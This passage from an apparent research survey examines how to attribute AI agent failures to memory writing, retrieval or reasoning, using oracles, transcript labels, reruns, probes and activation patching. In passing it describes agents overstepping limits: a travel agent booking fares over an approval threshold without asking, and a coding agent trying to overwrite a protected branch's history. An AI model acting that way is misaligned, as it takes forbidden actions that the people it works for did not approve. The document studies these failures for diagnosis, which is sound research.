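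Zhu and colleagues use a check of this kind for memories without a search step. If the right value is still in the memory, they count the error as a reading error, and if it is gone, as a writing error. This rule can misclassify writing errors. In one case, a user had said they were loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence, and GPT-4o mini recorded it in its notebook as the user's preferred store. When asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, the model named one that a neighbour used. Under the rule, this would count as a reading error because VelvetEssence was still in the notebook, although the model caused the error when it wrote the note.

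### Preferences that an agent recalls but doesn't act on

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) asks a recall question and an action question about the same preference, in separate sessions so that one doesn't influence the other. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall question is whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The action question asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic and doesn't mention allergies.

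The user reveals each preference in one of three ways. In the explicit version, the user says that pollen gives them hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days near blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

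The agent used Mem0 with GPT-4o mini. In 722 cases across 1,000 preferences with three versions each, it passed the recall question but failed the action question. Feng and colleagues reran the action question in these cases, first with the original conversation passage and then with the preference itself, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." They called the original error a retrieval failure if the agent passed with the passage, a comprehension failure if it passed only with the stated preference, and an application failure if it passed with neither.

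| Type of failure | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All 722 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

In the application cases, the agent suggested an unsuitable picnic even after it was told about the allergy. These cases are the clearest evidence that the agent failed to use information it had, and their share hardly changed with how the user had revealed the preference.

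The split between retrieval and comprehension is less secure. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and the agent had passed the recall question in all 722 cases, so the store probably held the preference in a usable form. Suppose it held "User has a pollen allergy", but the search for picnic advice didn't return it. GPT-4o mini might then fail to work out the allergy from the email about sneezing but succeed when given the preference directly. Feng and colleagues would count this as a comprehension failure, although the working system had failed to retrieve the stored fact. If every comprehension failure were of this kind, the retrieval share would be 83.7 per cent instead of 30.7. Supplying Mem0's own stored note, as Zhu and colleagues do in their oracle retrieval, would show how many are.

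Stating the preference also helps the model by different amounts in the three versions. When the user gave the preference explicitly, the statement repeats it without the surrounding text. When the preference has to be inferred, the statement supplies the conclusion that the user has an allergy, so the model's success with it doesn't show that the model merely needed easier access to the facts.

The choice of cases also keeps the retrieval share low. The analysis leaves out every case in which the agent failed the recall question, which is 1,191 of the 3,000 according to the reported recall rates. Many of these were probably failures to write to memory or read from it.

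### An oracle that also does some of the reasoning

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests models on criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, in which later entries can overturn earlier ones. For example, a later entry may show that a laboratory sample was contaminated, and the model must then identify which conclusions no longer hold and which are still supported by other evidence. The main results cover 1,414 questions and exclude 190 that models could often answer without the file.

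Eight models that received the whole case file averaged 14.8 per cent. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with the oracle, and they averaged 54.2 per cent. On the ordinary case files, those two scored 20.3 and 15.3 per cent, so their average rose by about 36 points with the oracle. Comparing their oracle average with the eight-model average gives a gap of 39 points.

This oracle replaces the case file with the structured data that a program used to generate it, rather than picking out the relevant passages. The data includes a graph of which conclusions depend on which evidence. In the contamination example, a model with the oracle can follow the listed links from the sample, while a model with the case file has to work out what each conclusion rests on. The 36 points therefore reflect both easier retrieval and reasoning that the model no longer has to do. Shorter text can't explain them,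 because the oracle's input was longer than the case file for both models.

Arya interprets the gap in two ways. It names retrieval as the main bottleneck on the three question types where the oracle helped most, by about 59 to 64 points. It also describes the overall gap as an improvement in reasoning that comes from the structured data. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The scores by question type are also rough, since each percentage is consistent with a group of 15 to 22 questions.

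On simple questions about dates and order, the best oracle score was 23.5 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent for the best model with the case file. The oracle scored lower because its structured data left out details of the narrative. Since it removed these details as well as adding help, its score isn't an upper limit.

A better test comes from systems that searched the case file and received about 7,000 to 9,000 tokens per question. They answered 20.6 per cent of questions correctly when the search had returned every entry needed for the answer, and 1.3 per cent when at least one was missing. The models therefore failed on about four in five questions even when they had all the evidence in its original wording and in a fairly short context. Some of these failures may be in-context retrieval failures, since the context also held irrelevant entries, but this result is much stronger evidence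 of reasoning failures than the oracle comparison.

Even human annotators who received just the relevant evidence answered only 63.0 per cent of a sample of 60 questions correctly. The oracle's accuracy fell from 100 per cent on evidence chains of three or four links to 50 per cent on chains of ten, although the data listed every link. An oracle that supplied only the needed entries, in their original words and without the graph, would show how much of the 36-point gain came from finding the evidence.

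### Assigning failures without an oracle

Yuan and colleagues combined their three search methods with three ways of storing conversations: as raw pieces, as extracted facts, or as one summary per session. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations. Another model judged whether each retrieved record was relevant, and the researchers used those judgments to classify every wrong answer. They did not run an oracle condition with perfect retrieval.

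Retrieval failures occurred on 11 to 46 per cent of all questions, and use failures on 4 to 8 per cent. Retrieval failures accounted for 61 to 91 per cent of wrong answers. This share is raised by counting facts that were never saved as retrieval failures, but lowered by counting a question that needs two records as a use failure when the search found only one of them.

The comparison between search methods is stronger evidence, because it changes the system. With raw conversation in the store, switching from keyword search to a combined search raised accuracy from 59.2 to 81.1 per cent. The combined search also used GPT-5.2 to select the best records, so a second, probably stronger model helped identify what was relevant.

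Yuan and colleagues conclude that how memories are written matters little, changing scores by 3 to 8 points for a given search method. But their results show a larger difference under keyword search, where summaries scored 62.7 per cent and extracted facts 49.4 per cent. Writing and retrieval evidently interact, since keyword search depends on which words the writing step kept.

### When the stored record is wrong

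Perfect retrieval doesn't help if the store holds an outdated fact. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory wrongly lists a project branch as unprotected. The agent therefore tries to overwrite the branch's shared history, which the project forbids. It had found the right record and drawn a sensible conclusion from it, so oracle retrieval would return the same record and lead to the same mistake.

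Peng and colleagues compare three versions of each task, in which the target record is correct, corrupted or removed, and hold everything else fixed. The difference in results between the correct and corrupted versions measures the effect of the error. Comparing the corrupted and removed versions shows whether a wrong record is worse than none. If the agent acts the same way with the correct record as without it, the record isn't influencing the action. They call a record decision-critical if changing or removing it changes the proposed action while the other inputs stay the same.

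With corrupted records, GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.7 per cent of 150 coding tasks right, and a repair system raised this to 93.3 per cent. The system checks facts against the project, asks the developer about intentions and screens the revised action for safety, so the gain can't be attributed to correcting the records alone.

The same problem occurs in practice. In a sample of 100 real coding sessions, Peng and colleagues found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite later evidence against it. Whether such a case is a failure of retrieval or reasoning depends on why the agent didn't use the newer evidence.

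### Why the retrieval shares differ

The table lists the shares of failures attributed to retrieval in these studies. The figures for Arya and for Yuan and colleagues are calculated from their results.

| Study | Failures examined | Share assigned to retrieval | What counts as retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Wrong answers about conversations | 61–91% | The search found too little, or the store lacked the fact |
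| Arya | Wrong or missing answers from systems that search case files | About 50% | The search missed at least one needed entry |
| Feng and colleagues | Preferences recalled but not acted on | 30.7% | The original passage fixed the error |
| Zhu and colleagues | One question that six systems got wrong | 3 of 6 | The right records from the store fixed the error |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. Many of Yuan and colleagues' questions ask directly for something said in a conversation, so a model with the right record has little left to do. Arya's questions require combining several entries, so a model can still make many mistakes after perfect retrieval. Feng and colleagues looked only at preferences the agent had already recalled once, which excludes most facts it had lost.

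The type of store also affects how an agent fails. With a word-for-word store, the agent can fail only at retrieving the text or using it. With a summary placed whole in the context, failures come mostly from information the summary left out. Calling both "memory failures" would hide that the first kind needs better search and the second a better summary.

A stronger model should fail less often at using the evidence it is given, so search would cause a larger share of the remaining failures even if the search itself hadn't changed. GPT-6 Luna almost never failed when given clean evidence, while GPT-4o mini often failed even with the passage in its context. The two models were tested on different tasks, so the studies don't measure how much of that difference is due to the model.

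The oracles do different amounts of the model's work. Zhu and colleagues also supply the competing facts, Feng and colleagues end by supplying only the preference, and Arya's oracle includes an explanation of how the evidence fits together. An oracle that does more of the work rescues more failures, so researchers who count every rescue as a retrieval failure will attribute a larger share of failures to retrieval when they use one. The same caution applies to the shares that researchers assign by reading transcripts.

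### A fact buried in the agent's own context

If the approval rule is still in the travel agent's context at step 70, the agent doesn't need to search a database for it. The reading errors in these studies therefore don't indicate how often the model would overlook the rule, and a better search index wouldn't help.

The findings about writing carry over much better, because compaction also involves writing. In one summary that Luna kept, the line about VelvetEssence moved from 40 per cent of the way through at session 8 to 93 per cent at session 30, as newer material was added ahead of it. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the program cut off the end, and the line was gone by session 35.

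The gap between recalling a fact and acting on it also appears when the model doesn't have to search for the fact. With the whole conversation history in its context, GPT-4o mini acted on only 16.3 per cent of the preferences it could recall when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model Feng and colleagues tested, acted on about two thirds. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced direct questions with tasks, such as asking for an email to the user's nutritionist instead of the nutritionist's name. Accuracy fell, even though the memories in the context often still included the name the model failed to use.

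Strong models seem to handle single facts well even in a long context, as Luna's 94 per cent shows. They do much worse when the answer requires combining many facts. In histories of 200 sessions, Luna had to say how many values a changing fact, such as the user's coworking space, had taken. With the whole history in its context, it was right 92 per cent of the time for facts with 6 values and 6 per cent for facts with 30. For the 30-value facts, it still gave the current value correctly 83 per cent of the time. Luna may have missed some of the changes, or found them all and miscounted. Giving it a list of the 30 relevant messages would help show which.

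None of these studies tests whether an agent can use a fact from the history of its own actions. Their conversations and case files don't contain a series of unapproved bookings that the agent might imitate. But a researcher could apply the same method to the travel run by collecting, at step 69, every message about spending limits, including those for hotels and meals, in the user's original words. One set of branches would receive only the current task and these messages. Another would receive the full history, with the messages in their original places. If the agent asks for approval only in the first set, it can apply the rule when given just the relevant messages, and something about the full history interferes. If it fails to ask in both, easier access to the messages wasn't enough.

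## Evidence read from transcripts and internal states

Rerunning a saved state many times is slow and works only if the researcher can restore the environment. Often only the transcript of a failed run remains. A person or another model can read the transcript and name a cause without running the agent again. A researcher who has the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes as it chooses an action.

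### Labels for missing and unused facts

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs for the HORIZON benchmark. GPT-5 and Claude models browsed websites, worked at a command line, queried databases or controlled a simulated robot. A language model then read the failed runs and labelled them using seven failure types.

Two of the types roughly match lost and unused facts. "Memory limitation" means that the history outgrew the context and the agent dropped something it needed. "Catastrophic forgetting" means that the fact is still in the context but the model doesn't attend to it. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term means that new training erases old skills.)

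A reader can check the first label against the saved context, but the second is a claim about attention, which a transcript cannot confirm. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent filters a shop for new items and much later puts a "renewed" one in the cart. The agent may have failed to retrieve the restriction, or retrieved it and assumed that "renewed" counted as new.

The line between forgetting and poor planning is also unclear. In HORIZON's example of a planning error, an agent that has to find the answer with the most votes leaves the page sorted by "New" and cites a recent comment with few votes. If the agent had lost track of the words "highest-upvoted", the label "forgetting" would fit the error equally well.

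Memory limitation and catastrophic forgetting accounted for at most 27.5 per cent of failures, a figure that also includes false assumptions. The rest were planning errors, misread instructions, problems with the environment and accumulated earlier errors. A single run can show several types of failure, but the shares add up to 100 per cent, so they don't measure how often a memory failure led to a bad plan.

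### Agreement between readers

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues compared readers on 40 failed runs. Agreement was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the model and one human. Both figures are kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers agree on 70 per cent of runs and would agree on 20 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. A kappa of 0.61 can therefore mean that readers disagree on about 30 per cent of runs. The model may have matched one human better than the experts matched each other because the researchers' calibration fitted it to that reader's habits.

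Agreement shows that readers apply the labels consistently, but they can all make the same mistake because they work from the same transcript and know how the run ended. In the travel booking, two readers would see the approval rule at step 4 and no mention of it at step 70. They might agree on the label "forgot the rule" and both be wrong, because the model could have retrieved the rule and decided, without writing this down, that it didn't cover return fares.

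Readers agree more easily about things they can look up. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, gave GPT-5-mini the correct answer to each question, everything in an agent's external memory, and everything its search had returned. The model then checked, in order:

1. whether any trace of the needed fact was in the store
2. whether the important details had survived
3. whether the search had returned the fact
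4. whether the agent had used it to answer correctly

The first failed check determines the label. On 100 examples, the model's labels matched human ones 98.4 per cent of the time. But "reasoning error" covers everything that fails only the last check, including cases where the search returned a fact and the agent overlooked it in its context. Because of the order of the checks, a missing fact always counts as a memory error, even if the agent would have misused it.

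*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels errors in tasks where an agent has to fill in a tool's settings from earlier conversations. Even in strong memory systems, the largest group of errors came from facts that the search missed. Errors where the search found a fact but the agent didn't use it became more common as memory improved. This can happen even if agents are no worse at using the facts they receive. Suppose an agent needs 100 facts and fails to use a quarter of those it receives. If its search finds 40, 60 are missing and 10 go unused. If a better search finds 80, 20 are missing and 20 go unused, so unused facts rise from 14 to 50 per cent of errors.

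The table shows how the labels in five papers correspond.

| Source | The needed fact was missing | The fact was available but the agent went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Memory limitation | Catastrophic forgetting |
| Bi and colleagues | Insufficient context | Context miss |
| *Mem2ActBench* | Retrieval miss | Retrieved-but-unused |
| Garg and colleagues | Storage, summary or retrieval error | Reasoning error |
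| *Chain-of-Memory* | Retrieval failure | Reasoning failure |

The match is inexact in places. For example, *Chain-of-Memory* also counts some facts overlooked in the middle of a long context as retrieval failures. No label in the last column reliably separates facts the model failed to find from facts it found but misapplied.

### Checking labels against the evidence alone

Garg and colleagues found few reasoning errors, while *Chain-of-Memory* attributed most of its 118 errors to reasoning and only 25.4 per cent to retrieval. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. MemFail is designed to make memory systems fail, and many of its questions are easy once the agent has the facts, such as which of the user's hats to pack for a trip.

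The questions behind the *Chain-of-Memory* figures often require more work. Of about 88 reasoning errors, 27 involved dates or the order of events, 26 involved counting or combining facts, and 15 involved preferences that the user had only implied. In another 12, the model used outdated information, which might be a retrieval failure if it never found the newer fact. In the last 8, it invented details. *Chain-of-Memory* doesn't report who labeled the errors or how.

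The paper's other results provide a rough check on the labels. With Qwen3-32B, the system made exactly 118 errors on the benchmark's 500 questions, so the labels probably cover every error. When the same model received only the passages that annotators had marked as evidence, it made 91 errors, or 27 fewer. This difference is close to the 30 errors labeled as retrieval failures.

The totals could match even if many individual labels are wrong, but the results by question type help check the labels. Errors on questions about time fell only from 41 to 39, so most of them do look like reasoning failures. Errors on questions that require several pieces of evidence fell from 40 to 25, but the paper doesn't show whether the 15 that disappeared were ones it had labelled as retrieval failures.

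### Labels tested on planted faults

To test failure labels against known causes, Bi and colleagues planted faults in successful runs, producing 303 failed runs in which they knew the type of fault and the step where it occurred. A model that read the whole transcript identified the right type in 18 to 21 per cent of runs and the right step in 2 to 4 per cent. Random guessing would identify the right type in about 10 per cent of runs, because there were ten types in roughly equal numbers.

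Their own system, AgentScope, named the right type in 42 to 46 per cent of runs and the right step in 28 to 31 per cent. It turns the transcript into a graph of steps and checks a formal rule for each type of failure. For example, an action mismatch occurs if, for some action at step *t*,

aligned(purpose at *t* − 1, action at *t*) = false.

The function aligned() prompts a language model to judge whether the action fits the stated purpose. The check for a context miss also relies on a model's judgement of whether the agent overlooked relevant history. The formal rules seem to help by narrowing the question, but they don't remove the need to judge what was relevant and whether the agent used it.

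These scores may not carry over to ordinary failures. For faults that involved several steps, the researchers edited the transcript after the run, so a planted context miss may look more obvious than a real one. The scoring also favours methods that list several types, because a method gets credit if any of them is correct.

### Where the chance of success falls

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared labels with reruns of real failures. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B and restarted them from many points, with an average of 331 continuations per run. If *V*(*t*) is the probability of success when the agent continues after step *t*, the loss at that step is

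*V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*).

The step with the largest drop in success is called the decisive step. In one run on Matplotlib, a plotting library, success fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none of 32 at step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

Four OpenAI models also read each run and named the first mistake, but only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step. The researchers measured the loss directly at 95 of the labelled steps. They found no loss at 64 and a loss of at least 20 percentage points at only 4.

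Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs. But each also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs included as a check, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate. A human reader reported a mistake in at most one of those runs, but 5 of the 10 steps tested from that reader's labels showed no measured loss.

The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Reads made up 81 per cent of decisive steps, but they also made up 75 per cent of all steps, so reading doesn't seem especially risky. Edits made up 6 per cent of decisive steps but received 31 per cent of the models' labels. The models may have detected a wrong idea only when the agent wrote it into the code.

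A decisive read doesn't show that retrieval failed, because the agent may have recovered everything in the file and then settled on the wrong explanation of the bug. Shen and colleagues also raise this possibility. Their method can locate where the agent lost its chance of success, but not which kind of failure caused the loss.

It also can't locate a mistake that the agent always makes. Suppose the travel agent misreads the approval rule every time it sees a suitable fare above 400 euros. Its chance of success is already zero before it misreads the rule at step 70, so the misreading doesn't lower that chance. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which leaves out tasks it always fails.

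The location of the decisive step is uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the method found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time and came within three steps 47 per cent of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps with no single large drop. At most labelled steps, the researchers ran 16 continuations on each side. When about half of the continuations succeed, the difference between the two sides has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the researchers could have missed modest drops. The figure of 7 in 188 may therefore understate how well the readers did.

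Still, the labels were a poor guide to when to abandon a run and start from scratch. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting where the measured values favoured it would raise expected success from 44 to 57 per cent, assuming that this never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Restarting at the point a model labelled would lower expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also found mistakes in successful runs.

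### Whether a diagnosis repairs the run

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether acting on it fixes the failure. In ReplayRCA, 13 models read 62 failed runs of agents that handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. For each run, a model named one step and one replacement action, which could not include a message to the agent. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. The score is the gain over rerunning the agent from the same step without the replacement.

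Grok 4.7 raised success the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the least, by 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning-effort setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 points at a higher setting.

When a model diagnosed the failure at the step most other models chose, its diagnosis raised success by 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 points for diagnoses at other steps. But across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra chose the most common step in 87 per cent of runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in repairs.

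More than one diagnosis of the same failed run can work. In one such run, the agent owed a customer compensation and sent an email that was missing something. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none.

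The new email supplies the right result, so it could fix either kind of failure. The lookup supplies only a fact and leaves the agent to work out the rest, so a successful repair suggests that the agent was missing information. Over all the runs, making the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points on average, and redoing the faulty action raised it by 46.5. However, many of the skipped facts had never entered the trajectory. Of the 33 failures in tasks with images, 17 were failures to gather information, because the agent never opened an image.

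Models can repair about half of these failures, even though they rarely find the decisive step in coding runs. A repair can work at any point from which the agent can still recover, and the model making it may simply know the right action. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could save the run. Canale and Soulis therefore caution that an effective repair doesn't identify the root cause.

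### What a probe can detect

A transcript contains only what the model wrote. To test whether it recovered the approval rule without mentioning it, a researcher can look at its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. A simple probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, training sets *w* and *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

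For the travel agent, the researcher could write many histories with different approval limits and train a probe to predict whether the limit is below 520 euros. The activations should come from the point where the model evaluates the fare, because a probe that works there would show that information about the limit had reached that point. A probe that works on the tokens of the rule itself would only show that the model had read the rule.

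In the best-known study of this kind, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures: When Transformers Know but Don't Tell* (2024), Lu, Gao and colleagues trained probes to predict where in a long prompt the needed information was. The activations often encoded its position even when the model answered incorrectly. They describe this as a gap between retrieving information and using it.

That gap is hard to classify as a reasoning failure, because a model might encode that the answer is in the twelfth passage and still fail to retrieve the answer itself. Lu and colleagues' title therefore claims somewhat more than a position probe can show.

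A model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations, because later layers may ignore the part the probe reads. For example, an agent's activations may encode a spending limit even though its choice of flight depends only on price and arrival time. The probe may also be picking up a related clue, such as how often the history mentions money, instead of the limit itself. A probe's failure to find the information is weak evidence that it is absent, since the model may encode it in a form the probe can't read.

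In the invented example, 4 of 20 unchanged branches asked for approval, but all 20 started from the same text. The model's activations for that text are the same in every branch, apart from rounding, so they can't explain why only some branches succeeded. To compare the branches, the probe has to read activations from after the model starts writing, since any difference has to appear there.

### Retrieval heads and changes to activations

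Some researchers look for the parts of a model that retrieve information from its context. Each layer divides its attention among many units called heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that focus on a word in the context as the model copies it into its answer. Fewer than 5 per cent of heads did this consistently enough to count as "retrieval heads".

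When these retrieval heads were switched off, the models stopped finding facts in long texts and made up answers instead, whereas switching off randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it changes the computation and includes a control. Switching off retrieval heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. A wrong conclusion after a long chain of reasoning can therefore start with a failed lookup partway through.

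*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selects attention heads by how strongly they attend to relevant passages when the model processes a question, even if they copy nothing. Models answered questions about long conversations better when given passages picked using these heads than when given the full text. The position adjustment that raised Qwen models' NoLiMa scores also changed how the models processed the text without changing the facts in it. All of these experiments used prepared prompts, so they don't show how retrieval works when an agent's own actions and mistakes fill the context.

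A similar intervention could test whether the travel agent uses a fact that a probe can read. The researcher prepares two histories that are identical except for the limit, which is 400 euros in one and 600 in the other. At step 70, they copy some of the activations from the 600-euro history into the 400-euro one. If the agent then asks for approval less often, the copied activations influence its decision. For the placebo, they copy activations from a history that differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as the hotel's name.

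To look for a retrieval failure, the researcher could copy activations from a branch with a reminder into one without it. If the agent then asks for approval, it was able to act correctly once it had that information. But activations from late layers may already contain the conclusion that the booking needs approval, in which case copying them would give the agent both the rule and its implication. Copying from early layers, soon after the model has processed the reminder, should leave more of the reasoning to the agent.

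This requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't do it with closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. Shen and colleagues' coding agent uses an open-weight model, and they can already restore its failed runs. In the Matplotlib run, a researcher could therefore test whether the activations after step 6 contained evidence against the wrong part of the code, and whether strengthening that evidence would have changed the agent's next action.

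## Why the shares of blame may not add up

A study that attributes 60 per cent of failures to retrieval and 40 per cent to reasoning treats the two as separate stages. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An agent has to recover a fact before it can reason from it.
2. The stages don't affect each other. An agent reasons equally well from a fact however hard it was to find, and finds it equally well whatever reasoning came before.
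3. Every failed run goes wrong at only one stage.

If all three conditions hold, perfect retrieval would prevent one group of failures, perfect reasoning would prevent the rest, and the two shares would add up to 100 per cent.

Some evidence supports the second premise. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) compares reasoning accuracy when a model had retrieved the necessary information and when it hadn't. Accuracy after failed retrieval was much lower for information in the middle of the prompt, but after successful retrieval, position made almost no difference for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Other evidence counts against the premise. The models that Du and colleagues tested often failed to solve problems in long prompts even when they could recite them.

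The third premise can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose retrieval succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and reasoning independently succeeds in half of them. On average, 40 runs succeed, 10 fail only at retrieval, 40 fail only at reasoning, and 10 fail at both. Perfect retrieval alone would fix 10 runs, and perfect reasoning alone would fix 40. These shares add up to only 50 of the 60 failures because the other 10 need both repairs.

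### A benchmark designed to separate the stages

In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two losses separately. Their questions come from recent theoretical papers, and each requires certain concepts, such as a theorem. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models under four conditions.

| What the model receives with the question | Accuracy |
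|---|---|
| Nothing else | 55.9% |
| A list of the needed concepts | 75.4% |
| Documents that contain the concepts | 62.9% |
| The same documents and others on related topics | 51.2% |

By subtraction, extracting the concepts from documents accounts for 12.5 points of the loss, and distraction by the other documents accounts for 11.7. The remaining 24.6 points would be due to reasoning errors.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2 to 53.7 per cent. If retrieval only supplied facts to a separate reasoning stage, extra documents might not help, but they shouldn't do harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that models given the documents abandoned a workable line of reasoning and didn't find a better one in them. Ying and colleagues also cut the middle out of very long inputs, which may have removed some of the evidence.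 That could explain why the documents helped so little, but not why scores fell below those for the question alone.

Listing the concepts didn't guarantee that the models used them either. For the five models that Ying and colleagues examined more closely, another model judged that the answers applied only about 69 per cent of the listed concepts.

### Looking up a value after a maths problem

An agent often has to reason before it knows which fact it needs. Suppose the company's travel policy sets a different spending limit for each length of trip. The agent has to count the nights before it can look up the right limit, so a counting mistake leads it to retrieve the wrong one.

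*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether reasoning also makes the lookup itself harder. Its prompts contain a long table that pairs numeric keys with random strings. In the direct task, the prompt states the key and the model has to return the matching string. In the other task, the model first has to solve a maths problem to get the key.

A third condition started from runs in which the model solved the maths problem correctly. When the model began to look up the string, the researchers inserted the correct key and the exact start of its row, so the model only had to copy the rest. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for "short" prompts (4,000 to 32,000 tokens) and "long" prompts (64,000 to 128,000 tokens).

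| Model | Direct, short | After maths, short | Row start supplied, short | Direct, long | After maths, long | Row start supplied, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
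| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Every model did much worse after the maths problem. If the stages were independent, accuracy after maths would equal maths accuracy multiplied by direct lookup accuracy. For Llama with short prompts, maths accuracy would then be only about 34 per cent (27.1 / 80.6), but Whitecross and Rahimi report that it stayed high at every length.

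Supplying the start of the row recovered only part of the loss. In one run, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880 but gave the wrong string, even after the researchers supplied the start of the row. The wrong string was the same both times. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models mainly had trouble copying from the context after reasoning, and suggest that the reasoning text distracted them.

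The amount of reasoning text doesn't explain the losses in accuracy well. In short prompts, ProLong wrote only 91 more tokens than in the direct task and lost 90 per cent of its accuracy. R1-Distill wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens and still lost almost half. R1-Distill tried to look up the string in only 41 per cent of the short runs where it had solved the maths problem. Many of its errors therefore weren't failed lookups.

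The order of the text may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that lookup became nearly perfect when the question came before the material as well as after it. In some of the direct prompts, the key comes before the table, so the model can recognise the right row as it processes it. A maths problem in the same place doesn't allow this, because the model solves it only after processing the table, and supplying the key later doesn't help the model recognise the row during processing. An experiment could test this explanation by stating the key before the table but making the model solve an unrelated maths problem before it answers. If accuracy fell as far as in the original experiment, the reasoning text would be the likely cause.

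### Explicit recall spans

Whitecross and Rahimi then trained two of the models to mark their lookups. A model opens a "recall span" by writing a special token. Until it closes the span, it can only copy one passage word for word from the prompt or its own earlier output. The copy is always accurate, but the model can still choose the wrong passage.

The table shows accuracy on a separate set of test problems.

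| Model | Direct, short | After maths, short | Direct, long | After maths, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 23.0% | 47.1% | 7.5% |
| With recall spans | 98.3% | 97.6% | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% | 13.3% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| With recall spans | 98.3% | 90.9% | 86.8% | 51.7% |

On short prompts, Qwen's gap between the two tasks shrank from 51 points to less than 1. Exact copying accounts for some of the reduction. When the researchers trained Qwen the same way but let it write freely inside the spans, accuracy after maths fell from 92.8 to 72.1 per cent across all lengths, while direct lookup fell only from 96.7 to 89.5 per cent.

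Even 72.1 per cent is far above the original model's accuracy. The training included 2,000 problems of this kind, and no version was trained on them without recall spans, so practice may explain much of the gain. In the longest prompts, the Llama version used recall spans less often, and its accuracy fell. Failing to start a needed lookup is arguably a reasoning failure, because the model has chosen its next step badly, even though the missing fact makes it look like a retrieval failure.

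### Lookups within a chain of reasoning

The same difficulty can arise when an agent searches for documents after reasoning for a while. In *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models reason, search once and then answer. The search always returned every document needed for the answer, but the answers got worse the more the models had reasoned before searching.

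Placing the documents both before and after the reasoning reduced the loss. Yu and colleagues treat the problem as a failure to integrate knowledge, since the search had succeeded. Under this report's definitions, at least some of these errors would be in-context retrieval failures, because the models did better when the same documents were easier to reach.

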